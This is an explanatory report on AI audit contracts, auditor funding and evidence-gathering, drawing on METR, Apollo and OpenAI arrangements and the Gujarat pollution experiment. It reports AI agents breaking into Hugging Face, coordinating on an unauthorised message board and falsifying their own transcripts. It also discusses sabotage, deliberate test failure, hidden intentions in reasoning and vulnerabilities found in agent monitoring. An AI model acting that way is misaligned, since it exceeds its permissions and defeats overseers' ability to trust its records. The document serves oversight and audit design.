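In the pilot, METR sent the companies a draft one week before publication, explicitly as notice rather than for approval, and then made minor edits. A strong clause would set a similar deadline, limit comments to factual errors and confidential material, and leave the final decision to the auditor. It could also require a record of every comment and the change it led to, because readers can't judge the changes without one. Reuters reported, for example, that METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI.

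No contract clause can stop an auditor from censoring itself. METR admits that it left some unflattering claims out of the pilot report when they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also says that its need to stay on good terms with the companies influenced which redactions it challenged.

Redaction, the removal of material before others read a report, can do as much damage as a veto if the contract doesn't limit it. The pilot's terms were loose. Companies could remove anything non-public about themselves, and METR did not have to mention every removal. The terms were weaker still for METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two could not independently disclose redactions at all. Under METR's October agreement with Anthropic, Anthropic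 can redact only narrowly defined categories of material, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was removed.

Anthropic and METR had already tried something similar with Anthropic's risk reports. METR (2025) found the redactions in one public report justified on balance and accurately marked. For a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again read the unredacted text and discussed the redactions. But this method can miss evidence that a developer leaves out instead of redacting. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had no specific redactions to comment on, although Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that the public could not see. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to exclude that evidence. A redaction clause should therefore also cover omitted evidence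 that a conclusion depends on.

OpenAI's terms for Apollo allow the company to ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This protection is useful, but unfavourable findings will often rest on confidential evidence. To make the rule enforceable, the contract should oblige OpenAI to give a written reason for each redaction.

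The terms on staff interviews are more troubling. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests that it is accurate or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from an auditor who mistakes an offhand remark for a fact. But if an engineer says that a manager ignored a warning, Apollo can't publish the accusation unless the company confirms it or Apollo finds proof, which may lie outside its access. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to attest, but readers still won't learn what the engineer said. Stronger terms would let the auditor publish the account without the engineer's name, labeled as unconfirmed and printed beside the company's reply.

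### Publication and silent exit

An auditor that controls the wording of its report still needs the right to publish it. Transluce cannot share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models the public knows least about. A strong clause requires the auditor to publish by a fixed date and to describe its methods, its limits and the questions it could not answer. Apollo's terms come close to this standard because it will publish two reports with all of these details, but neither side has announced a date.

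From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. A summary can leave out a lot, so the contract will still matter for deciding what else is published.

METR's pilot gave every company a silent exit, the right to withdraw for any reason without the public learning that it had taken part. The right lasted until the company approved the release of its non-public information. Because METR prepared the private reports before that point, a company could read METR's conclusions about itself, dislike them, and withdraw without the public knowing. The four companies in the report all stayed, but readers cannot know whether any others joined and left.

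Allowing silent exit may have been necessary to get four competitors to try an unfamiliar process, and it was probably a reasonable concession for a first pilot. It is a bad term for an audit that is supposed to reassure the public, because nobody can criticise a company for a withdrawal they never hear about. A strong clause lets either side end the audit but allows the auditor to publish the dates, the reason given and its findings so far. Announcing the audit at the start, as OpenAI did in November, also helps, because people will notice if one of its four assessors leaves early.

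### Disputes and liability

OpenAI's excerpts do not deal with disputes, liability or indemnity, so an auditor has to work out its own position on them.

If the contract has no procedure for disputes, a developer can often win one by waiting. Suppose that in the third week of a four-week audit, the developer claims that a training log is a trade secret. A court might take months to decide, and a clause that refers the question to the developer's senior managers leaves it with people who have an interest in the answer. A better clause names a neutral expert, bound to secrecy, who reads the log and decides within five working days whether it belongs to an excluded category. The clause also extends the auditor's deadline by the same number of days. If the dispute is about scope, the expert can compare the request with the list in the contract.

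A liability clause sets how much one side owes the other if something goes wrong. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses, for example if an outsider sues. In a weak contract, a small non-profit accepts unlimited liability for leaks and indemnifies one of the world's most valuable companies. The non-profit's lawyers will then advise it to cut anything the developer might call confidential, so the developer gets a cautious report without having to ask for redactions.

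A strong contract caps the auditor's liability for honest mistakes and protects it from claims over findings it publishes in good faith under the agreed procedure. It also requires the developer to pay the auditor's legal costs if someone else, such as a customer, sues over the report. The auditor remains fully liable for deliberate leaks. Developers can fairly object that a cap equal to the audit fee would hardly compensate them for the loss of a model's design. Insurance can cover part of the difference. The auditor can also reduce the risk by working only on the developer's computers, as METR does at Anthropic and Apollo does at OpenAI.

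### The promise of employee-level access

In September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face break-in alarmed the public, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised more than most of these contracts provide. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies, giving them access like that of employees, and letting them publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI, which also endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors.

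On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information.

Ten days later Anthropic kept much of its promise, but only for METR, which has the highest of three tiers of access the company is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without approval and challenge redactions in public. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after its current review. Starting a new evaluator on limited terms is understandable, but anyone who reads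 that an outside evaluator has examined Anthropic needs to know the evaluator's tier.

OpenAI's November agreements fell further short. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, complained to NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read staff's Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can in many cases approve research team members, and that it set different terms for each organisation. thezvi pointed out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the whole purpose of a compliance review. Transluce said that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

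The companies limit access mainly because they fear evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. In the October talks, the parties discussed having company staff watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible or a security risk. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said these assessors have deep access to the tools and models most important for assessing the company's safety claims. OpenAI adds that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

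Some of these limits are reasonable. A model's architecture could be very valuable to a competitor, and even METR cannot see it at Anthropic. But architecture can matter for safety. The researchers OpenAI fired had raised concerns about new designs that might make models harder to understand or control. An auditor could accept the exclusion and still ask the developer to state in writing whether a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Secrecy is a weaker reason for restricting conversations with staff, because Anthropic has similar secrets and still encourages its employees to talk to METR.

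### AEF-1 and other minimum terms

A developer can dictate terms more easily when each auditor negotiates alone. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the evaluators' industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum, gives auditors a common starting point. It sets minimum levels of independence, access and transparency for outside evaluations, and the two sides can agree on more. An auditor can attach AEF-1 to the contract and add a clause requiring the report to list every condition the developer did not meet, so that the public learns of any shortfall.

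Other proposals suggest terms to add. In September 2026 evaluators issued a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and access limits. OpenAI has publicly accepted some of these terms, saying in September that assessors should control their findings and that both sides should agree on scope and access before testing starts. An auditor negotiating with OpenAI can ask for the same wording in its contract.

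An auditor that cannot get all the terms it wants should compromise on scope before publication. A narrow audit can still be useful if the report states its limits. If the developer can veto the report, even an auditor with full access may be unable to warn anyone about what it found.

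## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A good contract can protect an auditor's findings in one audit, but the auditor may still soften them to get hired for the next one. In most fields the audited organisation chooses its auditor and pays it, an arrangement known as auditee-pays. The new American laws and bills on AI would mostly keep this arrangement. According to AI Frontiers, developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them under the FRONTIER Act and Connecticut's scheme.

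### Why a flat fee is not enough

Few auditors would accept a fee that depended on a clean report, but even a flat fee leaves them a reason to be lenient, because the developer can hire someone else next year. Suppose an auditor finds that a company skipped a required sign-off on three of its twenty model releases. The auditor could defend either "did not comply" or "complied, with exceptions". The auditor earns the same fee either way, but the milder report is more likely to lead to another contract.

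An AI auditor also depends on the developer for access to future models. Brundage and colleagues warn that this puts implicit pressure on auditors to avoid findings that could lead the developer to refuse them access. They also warn that bias towards the client can be unconscious, so an auditor's sincere belief in its own independence is weak evidence that it is independent.

### The Gujarat experiment

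The best evidence on what happens when companies pay their own auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories.

Since 1996 a court order had required such plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured pollution on three visits and sent the results to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The system already had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

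These safeguards did not work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably did not take all the samples. The companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), adds that many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their auditing business because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

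The researchers left 240 plants in the old system and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new one with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-check 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
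4. In the second year, the fund paid for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, the new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some false reporting continued, as 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

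In Gujarat, some audit firms audited both plants that had hired them and plants assigned to them during the same period. They reported higher pollution at the assigned plants, so the improvement cannot be due entirely to recruiting better auditors. Different incentives made the same firms more honest, which is encouraging because some psychologists had argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are closely involved with a client.

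The plants also polluted less. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the four researchers' own research network, puts the fall at 28%. This result is less certain than the one on honesty. The fall in air pollution alone was too small to rule out chance, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also affected the average, and capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves the estimated effect. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties.

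The researchers tested the four changes together, so they could not measure how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped. The changes also reinforce one another. Without random assignment, for instance, auditors who face re-checks can still win work from plants by being known as lenient.

### What developers could copy without a regulator

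The law required Gujarat's audits, and the regulator could act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. Duflo and colleagues presume that plants reduced their pollution because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. Even though the regulator had these powers, 30% of the plants in the new system submitted no audit report each year.

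A parallel trial shows that scrutiny may achieve little without consequences. The researchers arranged for retired officials to inspect some plants more often, which roughly doubled the number of inspections. The regulator issued more warnings but did not impose costly penalties significantly more often, and in the preliminary results pollution did not fall significantly.

AI developers could agree to copy all four changes, but they could not copy the powers behind them.

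| Change | How developers could copy it | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Agree in advance to accept any qualified auditor that a neutral body draws | A penalty for leaving after an unwelcome draw |
| Central fund | Pay several years' contributions before the first draw | A way to make companies renew |
| Re-checks | Let a second team rerun some tests and reread some records | A right of entry for the second team |
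| Pay for accuracy | Have the fund pay more when the second team confirms the results | A correct answer to compare with, where findings rest on judgement |

Re-checks may be the easiest change to start with, because a single developer can agree to them in its contract. In Gujarat they cost about $180 per plant a year, roughly a fifth of the auditor's fee. They work much better for evidence that a second team can measure again, such as a model's score on a stored set of questions, than for a judgement about a company's safety culture.

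Random assignment is harder because there are few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI, including 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. A purely random draw could send specialists in AI deception to examine biological risks. The neutral body would have to draw from auditors qualified for the question, and for some questions only one auditor may be qualified.

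Gujarat's regulator made random assignment permanent in 2015, using software so that neither officials nor auditors have a say in who audits which plant. 3ie, which funded the research, attributes the reform partly to court supervision, citizen activism and broad agreement, even among the plants and auditors, that the old system had failed. AI developers have not yet reached a similar agreement about companies paying their own auditors.

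### Rating shopping before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid the agencies to rate them. Scholl recounts in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an analyst doubted that a bundle deserved the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. This is called rating shopping. Agencies lost business immediately for being strict, but any penalties for leniency came years later.

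Scholl's article is an opinion piece, but research that Duflo and colleagues summarise supports its view of the incentives. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at one rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings of complex debt securities judged them more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued ratings, and the difference between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Neither study shows a client switching agencies, but both suggest that the hope of future business affected the ratings. In a theoretical model, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) found that more competition between agencies could make ratings less informative.

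Under the White House Accord, each AI developer picks its own auditor, so it could likewise ask several how they would read its safety framework and hire the most lenient. An auditor can make this a little harder by collecting its fee before it starts, as New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to do in 2008. It can also ask for the right to tell its successor why it left.

### Other ways to pay for audits

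METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments or model evaluations, and is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals. It now also turns down donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in an earlier fundraising appeal that it was open to such donations if they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers.

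METR accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies, both for evaluations and for its general research and engineering. Barnes named this as one of METR's conflicting incentives, since several companies provided it even when METR was not evaluating their models. Free use is worth money, and a company can withdraw it. An auditor that accepts free use should publish how much other customers would pay for the same amount.

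Apollo Research generally asks for a market-rate fee until the field develops a better arrangement, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It rejects fees that depend on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. These rules are sensible, but the published version doesn't limit how much of Apollo's income can come from one developer.

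Donors already fund auditing on a considerable scale. The charity METR had revenue of $13.6 million and expenses of $8.2 million in 2025, according to Impala's profile *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*. The Audacious Project, a group of donors, awarded about $38 million to a joint project of METR and the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR, according to PulseAugur's *METR and RAND receive $38M from Audacious Project for AI safety evaluations*. The taxpayer-funded UK AI Security Institute receives £66 million a year. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 to Epoch, which studies AI progress but does not audit developers.

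Donations free auditors from relying on their clients' money, but donors can change their priorities. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small for a growing field. They propose that leading companies each pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company, so even the smallest contribution would exceed METR's entire spending in 2025. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the auditors, and rotate them so that none grew too close to one company.

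An industry fund would come closest to the Gujarat system without needing a law, especially if it drew auditors at random. But companies could stop contributing after a harsh report. Koivula and Tlaie also want the developers' own Frontier Model Forum to get the fund started, so the fund's rules would need to keep developers out of decisions about auditors. Scholl objects that random assignment removes the competition that is supposed to make auditors improve. Paying auditors for accuracy could restore some of that competition.

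An insurer that underestimates a developer's risks may lose its own money, so Brundage and colleagues consider insurers natural clients for auditors. AI Frontiers favours making liability insurance mandatory. Without a mandate, a developer could go uninsured or look for an undemanding insurer. Insurers also lose no more than the policy limit, so they have little reason to study disasters that would cost far more.

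Customers could also pay for audits, particularly banks and hospitals that need to know whether a model is safe to use. But each would prefer that another customer paid, and Scholl expects some to prefer lightly checked products with better features, because much of the harm could fall on other people. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any single arrangement, because there is so little evidence on the alternatives. An industry fund with random assignment deserves to be tried first, since there is at least some evidence for it from Gujarat.

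### Limits on fees, shares and job moves

Until such a fund exists, auditors who charge fees can limit their dependence on any one client, using benchmarks from financial auditing. Under the international ethics code for accountants, a firm that earns more than 15% of its fees from one listed audit client for two years in a row must tell those who oversee the client and consider an outside review of its work. After five such years it must normally resign. British rules generally bar a firm from auditing a listed company that will regularly provide more than 10% of its fee income.

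These limits are hard to meet in AI because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. An auditor funded entirely by fees would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15% of its income, and ten to keep each at 10%. To meet the limits, it would also need donations, government contracts or work in other industries. An auditor that can't yet meet them should publish each developer's share of its income, counting free use of the developer's models as income.

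Shares in a developer can bias individual auditors. Many people with the skills to audit developers have worked at AI companies, and Koivula and Tlaie note that former employees often cannot sell their shares for some time after leaving. Apollo excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. An auditor should extend this rule to the managers who approve the report.

An auditor may also hope to work for the developer. METR competes with AI companies for staff, and Barnes complained of the "skyrocketing" pay those companies offer. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for moves between auditors and developers in both directions. In financial auditing, American law bars a firm from auditing a listed company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year. An AI auditor could adopt a similar one-year wait and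 take staff off an audit as soon as they discuss a job with the developer. Much longer waits would shrink an already tiny pool of qualified people.

### Why free audits still depend on access

An auditor that refuses fees still needs the goodwill of the companies it audits. METR charged nothing for its four-company pilot, but it offered the silent exit partly to preserve good relations. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety, although a customer choosing between the companies might have wanted those comparisons.

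An auditor that depends on a developer for access can still criticize it. In May 2026 METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case about the risks of automating AI research. METR found that a staff survey in Anthropic's report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic still gave METR its highest tier of access that October. But METR is well known, and journalists would have noticed if Anthropic had shut it out after a critical review. A small, little-known auditor would be easier to drop.

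## Gathering evidence the developer may refuse

Unlike a court, an auditor of an AI developer cannot order the company to hand over documents. If the developer refuses a request, the auditor can only ask again, look for the same facts elsewhere, or report the refusal. Before fieldwork begins, the auditor should therefore list the evidence needed to decide whether each criterion is met, along with a second source for that evidence in case the developer withholds it.

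### Fieldwork, step by step

Fieldwork usually starts with a questionnaire, because written answers take the developer little effort and help the auditor decide where to look harder. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes a good example. Anthropic had argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR listed assumptions behind that argument, such as that Anthropic had never seen the model deliberately fail a test, and asked whether Anthropic could confirm each one, and why.

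A questionnaire shows only what the developer is willing to put in writing, and an answer can be wrong even if nobody lies. Anthropic, for example, first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to leave its bad intentions out of the text that people check. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A developer that wanted to mislead could give a literally true answer to a loosely worded question, so the auditor should define the terms in its questions and ask for the evidence behind each answer.

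Documents show what people in the company knew and decided, and when. Those written before the audit deserve more weight than those prepared for it. Anthropic gave METR the evidence it had used earlier to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed one of its danger thresholds, and an internal team's draft critique of the sabotage report. A developer can mislead an auditor by handing over only some documents, such as the final approval of a release but not the draft in which an engineer objected. The auditor can ask for an index of the files, choose from it, and check editing histories. It should also record which version of each document it read. METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's later report on Claude Opus 4.6 and promised a further update if the published text changed in ways that affected its opinions.

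*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to the model itself into three levels, called black-box, grey-box and white-box. With black-box access, the auditor sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning. This can prove that the model has a dangerous ability, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a safeguard may be hiding the ability. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word, which makes test results less noisy. White-box access exposes everything and lets the auditor retrain the model to see whether a hidden ability appears.

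Deeper access makes auditors less likely to miss a danger, but it also exposes more information to theft. Word probabilities, for example, can help an outsider work out a model's size. Auditors also need time, and Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. A developer could also mislead an auditor by supplying a safer model than the one it deploys. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking for this by comparing the deployed model against a statistical signature of the audited one.

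Logs record what the systems did, but there are usually too many to read, so the auditor has to take a sample. If 100 records drawn at random contain no breach of the rules, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all the records contain one. That isn't enough assurance if a single breach could be catastrophic. If one record in 10,000 contains a breach, a random sample of 100 will contain no breach about 99% of the time. The auditor therefore needs targeted searches as well as random samples, and should draw both from the full set of records, because even a developer that picks only the dates can keep the worst records out.

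The auditor can look for gaps by comparing two records of the same events. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) did this in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. The investigators took 100 random messages from the board and searched the agents' transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, although missing fragments reduced the activity they could see to a little over 90%. Even an honest developer may hand over unreliable logs, because AI agents can tamper with them. In this case, the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts.

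Interviews show how written rules work in practice, and often reveal which documents to request next. The developer can mislead the auditor by coaching staff or by offering interviewees who know little. To guard against this, METR asked to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers to the questionnaire. Anthropic called for volunteers on its internal chat system and allowed private one-to-one conversations. METR completed only one such interview before publishing, and found no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check on a long list of assumptions, so an auditor should start booking interviews in the first week.

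The auditor can repeat a sample of the developer's own tests to find out whether the company ran them as described. It should first get a list of every run, including the abandoned ones, and choose the sample from that list. Otherwise a company that ran a test ten times could supply the settings for its most flattering result. Repeating a test doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing, and a new test helps only if it matches what is being audited. METR considered checking Anthropic's monitoring with its own collection of bad behaviour by models, but dropped the idea because the examples did not closely match what Anthropic was monitoring for.

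Auditors will be unable to verify some facts themselves. METR, for example, could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power used for its newer models. In these cases the auditor can ask the developer for a written attestation, a formal statement that something is true. OpenAI attested that the transcripts it gave Wijk and colleagues were unredacted, and they noticed no evidence to the contrary. An attestation makes someone answerable for a false statement, but an executive can avoid learning bad news and then sign in good faith. The attestation should therefore name the signer, describe what that person did to check, and commit the company to correcting any errors. The audit report should identify each conclusion that depends on an attestation alone.

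### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can both claim to have "examined the company's safeguards" after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves. At each level, auditors get all the access of the previous level and more.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Status in December 2026 |
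|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model; a few internal documents; the company's own statements | The auditor's own tests; document review; interviews with key staff | Reached |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to important systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use and decisions; staff from several departments | Repeating some company tests; checking that audited and deployed models match; comparing policy with practice | Parts of it reached; no known audit rated at this level |
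| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; internal safety communications; all relevant staff | Continuous monitoring; reviewing major decisions as the company makes them | Not reached |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all systems; inspections at short notice | Separate audit teams checking the same facts; physical tests of computing hardware | Not reached |

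The levels differ most in how far the auditor trusts the developer. At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, but can still discover a dangerous ability or an obvious conflict between policy and paperwork. At AAL-2, the auditor can catch carelessness and selective reporting of test results, but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving them and may miss a model it never disclosed. AAL-3 should expose most concealment. AAL-4 draws on arms control treaty verification and is meant to catch even a well-funded company that cheats.

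Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they judged that some recent assessments had reached AAL-1. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027, if people invested in the necessary tools.

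Auditors have since gained some of the access AAL-2 requires, but seldom all of it in one audit. Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI are long enough, for example, but OpenAI chooses whom Apollo may interview. METR's employee-level access at Anthropic looks like the best current chance of a full AAL-2 audit. AAL-3 is much further off, because it requires the authority to examine any system or decision, and no developer is known to have granted that. An auditor that rates its own work should base the rating on its weakest evidence, since months of access to a model reveal little about decisions the auditor never saw.

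### What to do after a refusal

Financial auditors have a procedure for managers who withhold evidence, and AI auditors can adapt it. The international standard *ISA 705 Revised*, published in South Africa by the audit regulator IRBA, applies when managers restrict an audit that has already begun. The auditor first asks them to lift the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor normally tells the people who oversee the company, usually the board, and looks for another way to get the evidence.

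Investigators can sometimes estimate information that a developer does not provide. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it could not feasibly reconstruct the time of each action in the agents' transcripts. The investigators estimated the times themselves, then tested their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

If nothing fills the gap, the auditor has a scope limitation and must decide how far it damages the conclusion. According to a guide by Ciferi, when the missing evidence could matter to readers but affects only part of the subject, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which is favourable "except for" that part. When the possible effects are also pervasive, the auditor disclaims, giving no opinion. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), the Irish regulator's edition, treats effects as pervasive if they spread beyond particular items, could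 represent a substantial proportion of the accounts, or are fundamental to readers' understanding.

Suppose an auditor is checking whether a developer followed its own release rules for 20 models. If the developer withholds the file on one minor model, the auditor can give a qualified conclusion, reporting that the developer followed the rules for the other 19 models and that the remaining one could not be checked. If the developer withholds the files on its four most capable models, a qualified conclusion would mislead, because those are the models readers care about. The auditor should then decline to give a conclusion, even though it has seen 80% of the files.

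For a gap this serious, the accounting standard requires the auditor to withdraw if that is legal and practicable, and otherwise to issue a disclaimer. An AI auditor should usually reverse that order. A company that needs audited accounts by law will have to explain why its auditor left, but an AI developer may not have to, and if it has a right to silent exit, the public may never learn that there was an auditor. A published disclaimer at least leaves a record. Withdrawal makes more sense if the developer has falsified evidence or won't let the auditor publish the limitation, because staying would lend the auditor's name to a process the auditor knows is unsound.

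Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a developer refuses access without adequate justification. They cite ISA 705 as a precedent, but under that standard auditors give an adverse opinion only when they have found misstatements. Missing evidence leads only to a qualification or a disclaimer. The accountants' rule is safer for an auditor without legal power, because a developer can attack an assumed failure as speculation but would find it very hard to dispute that the auditor could not tell. Readers can draw the harsher inference themselves if the report gives them the facts.

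When a developer refuses a request for evidence, the report should state what the auditor requested and when, how the developer replied and why, what else the auditor tried, and which criteria the auditor could not judge. An entry might read: "On 4 May we requested the release files for 14 internal models. The company supplied nine and withheld five as trade secrets. We reach no conclusion about those five." The auditor should show the developer this entry before publication, because some companies will supply the missing files once they see what the report would otherwise say.

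### Three cases compared

Three pieces of work by METR, two of them with Redwood Research, show how much the evidence can vary. METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025. Two separate teams worked at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Wijk and colleagues investigated the Hugging Face incident, while Rein and Kaufman tested how well the company monitored its own AI agents (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026).

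| | Anthropic's sabotage report | Hugging Face incident | OpenAI's agent monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | 29 July to 26 August 2026 | 21 July to 11 August 2026 |
| Time on site | None reported | Six days over three visits | Three weeks |
| Investigators | A small METR team | Three | Two |
| Access | Unredacted report, internal critique, test data, answers to questions | Transcripts with raw reasoning, message board data, one of the two models involved | Internal code, documentation and details of the monitoring system |
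| Employees | One structured interview, plus calls with staff | Nine researchers | About a dozen researchers and engineers |
| Volume | A few core documents, a questionnaire and five follow-up topics | About 1,300 transcripts; over 70,000 messages and files | Not stated; the work led to a 61-page internal report |
| Main stated limits | Could not verify some of the company's figures | Could not query the main model; relied heavily on AI analysis | Covered the system only as it stood on 21 July; did not verify fixes |

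The Anthropic review lasted longest but gathered the least independent evidence, because METR was criticising the company's argument rather than building its own. The criticism still led Anthropic to revise its report, which is largely why the number of issues fell from 6 significant and 17 minor in an earlier draft of the review to 3 and 9 in the final version. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but that conclusion depends on the accuracy of the company's answers, which METR could not publish.

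In the Hugging Face investigation, by contrast, there was more evidence than the three investigators could read in their six days. Each would have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes). They handed most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that such output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it misled them. An auditor in this position should use another company's model for at least part of the analysis, if the developer will allow it.

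The investigators established that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They learned less about the causes. OpenAI had deactivated the main model and said its own researchers could not use it either. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI did provide more data when the investigators pointed out gaps, and its two extra invitations made the investigation much stronger than a two-day visit would have been. According to The Decoder, METR wants incident investigators to be able to run every model involved and search the training data for similar behaviour.

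The monitoring review had the narrowest subject and probably the evidence best suited to its question. Its two researchers could read the code and then question the engineers who worked on the system. They found several vulnerabilities. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, OpenAI told them it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The public received only a broad summary, so outsiders can't judge how serious the vulnerabilities were.

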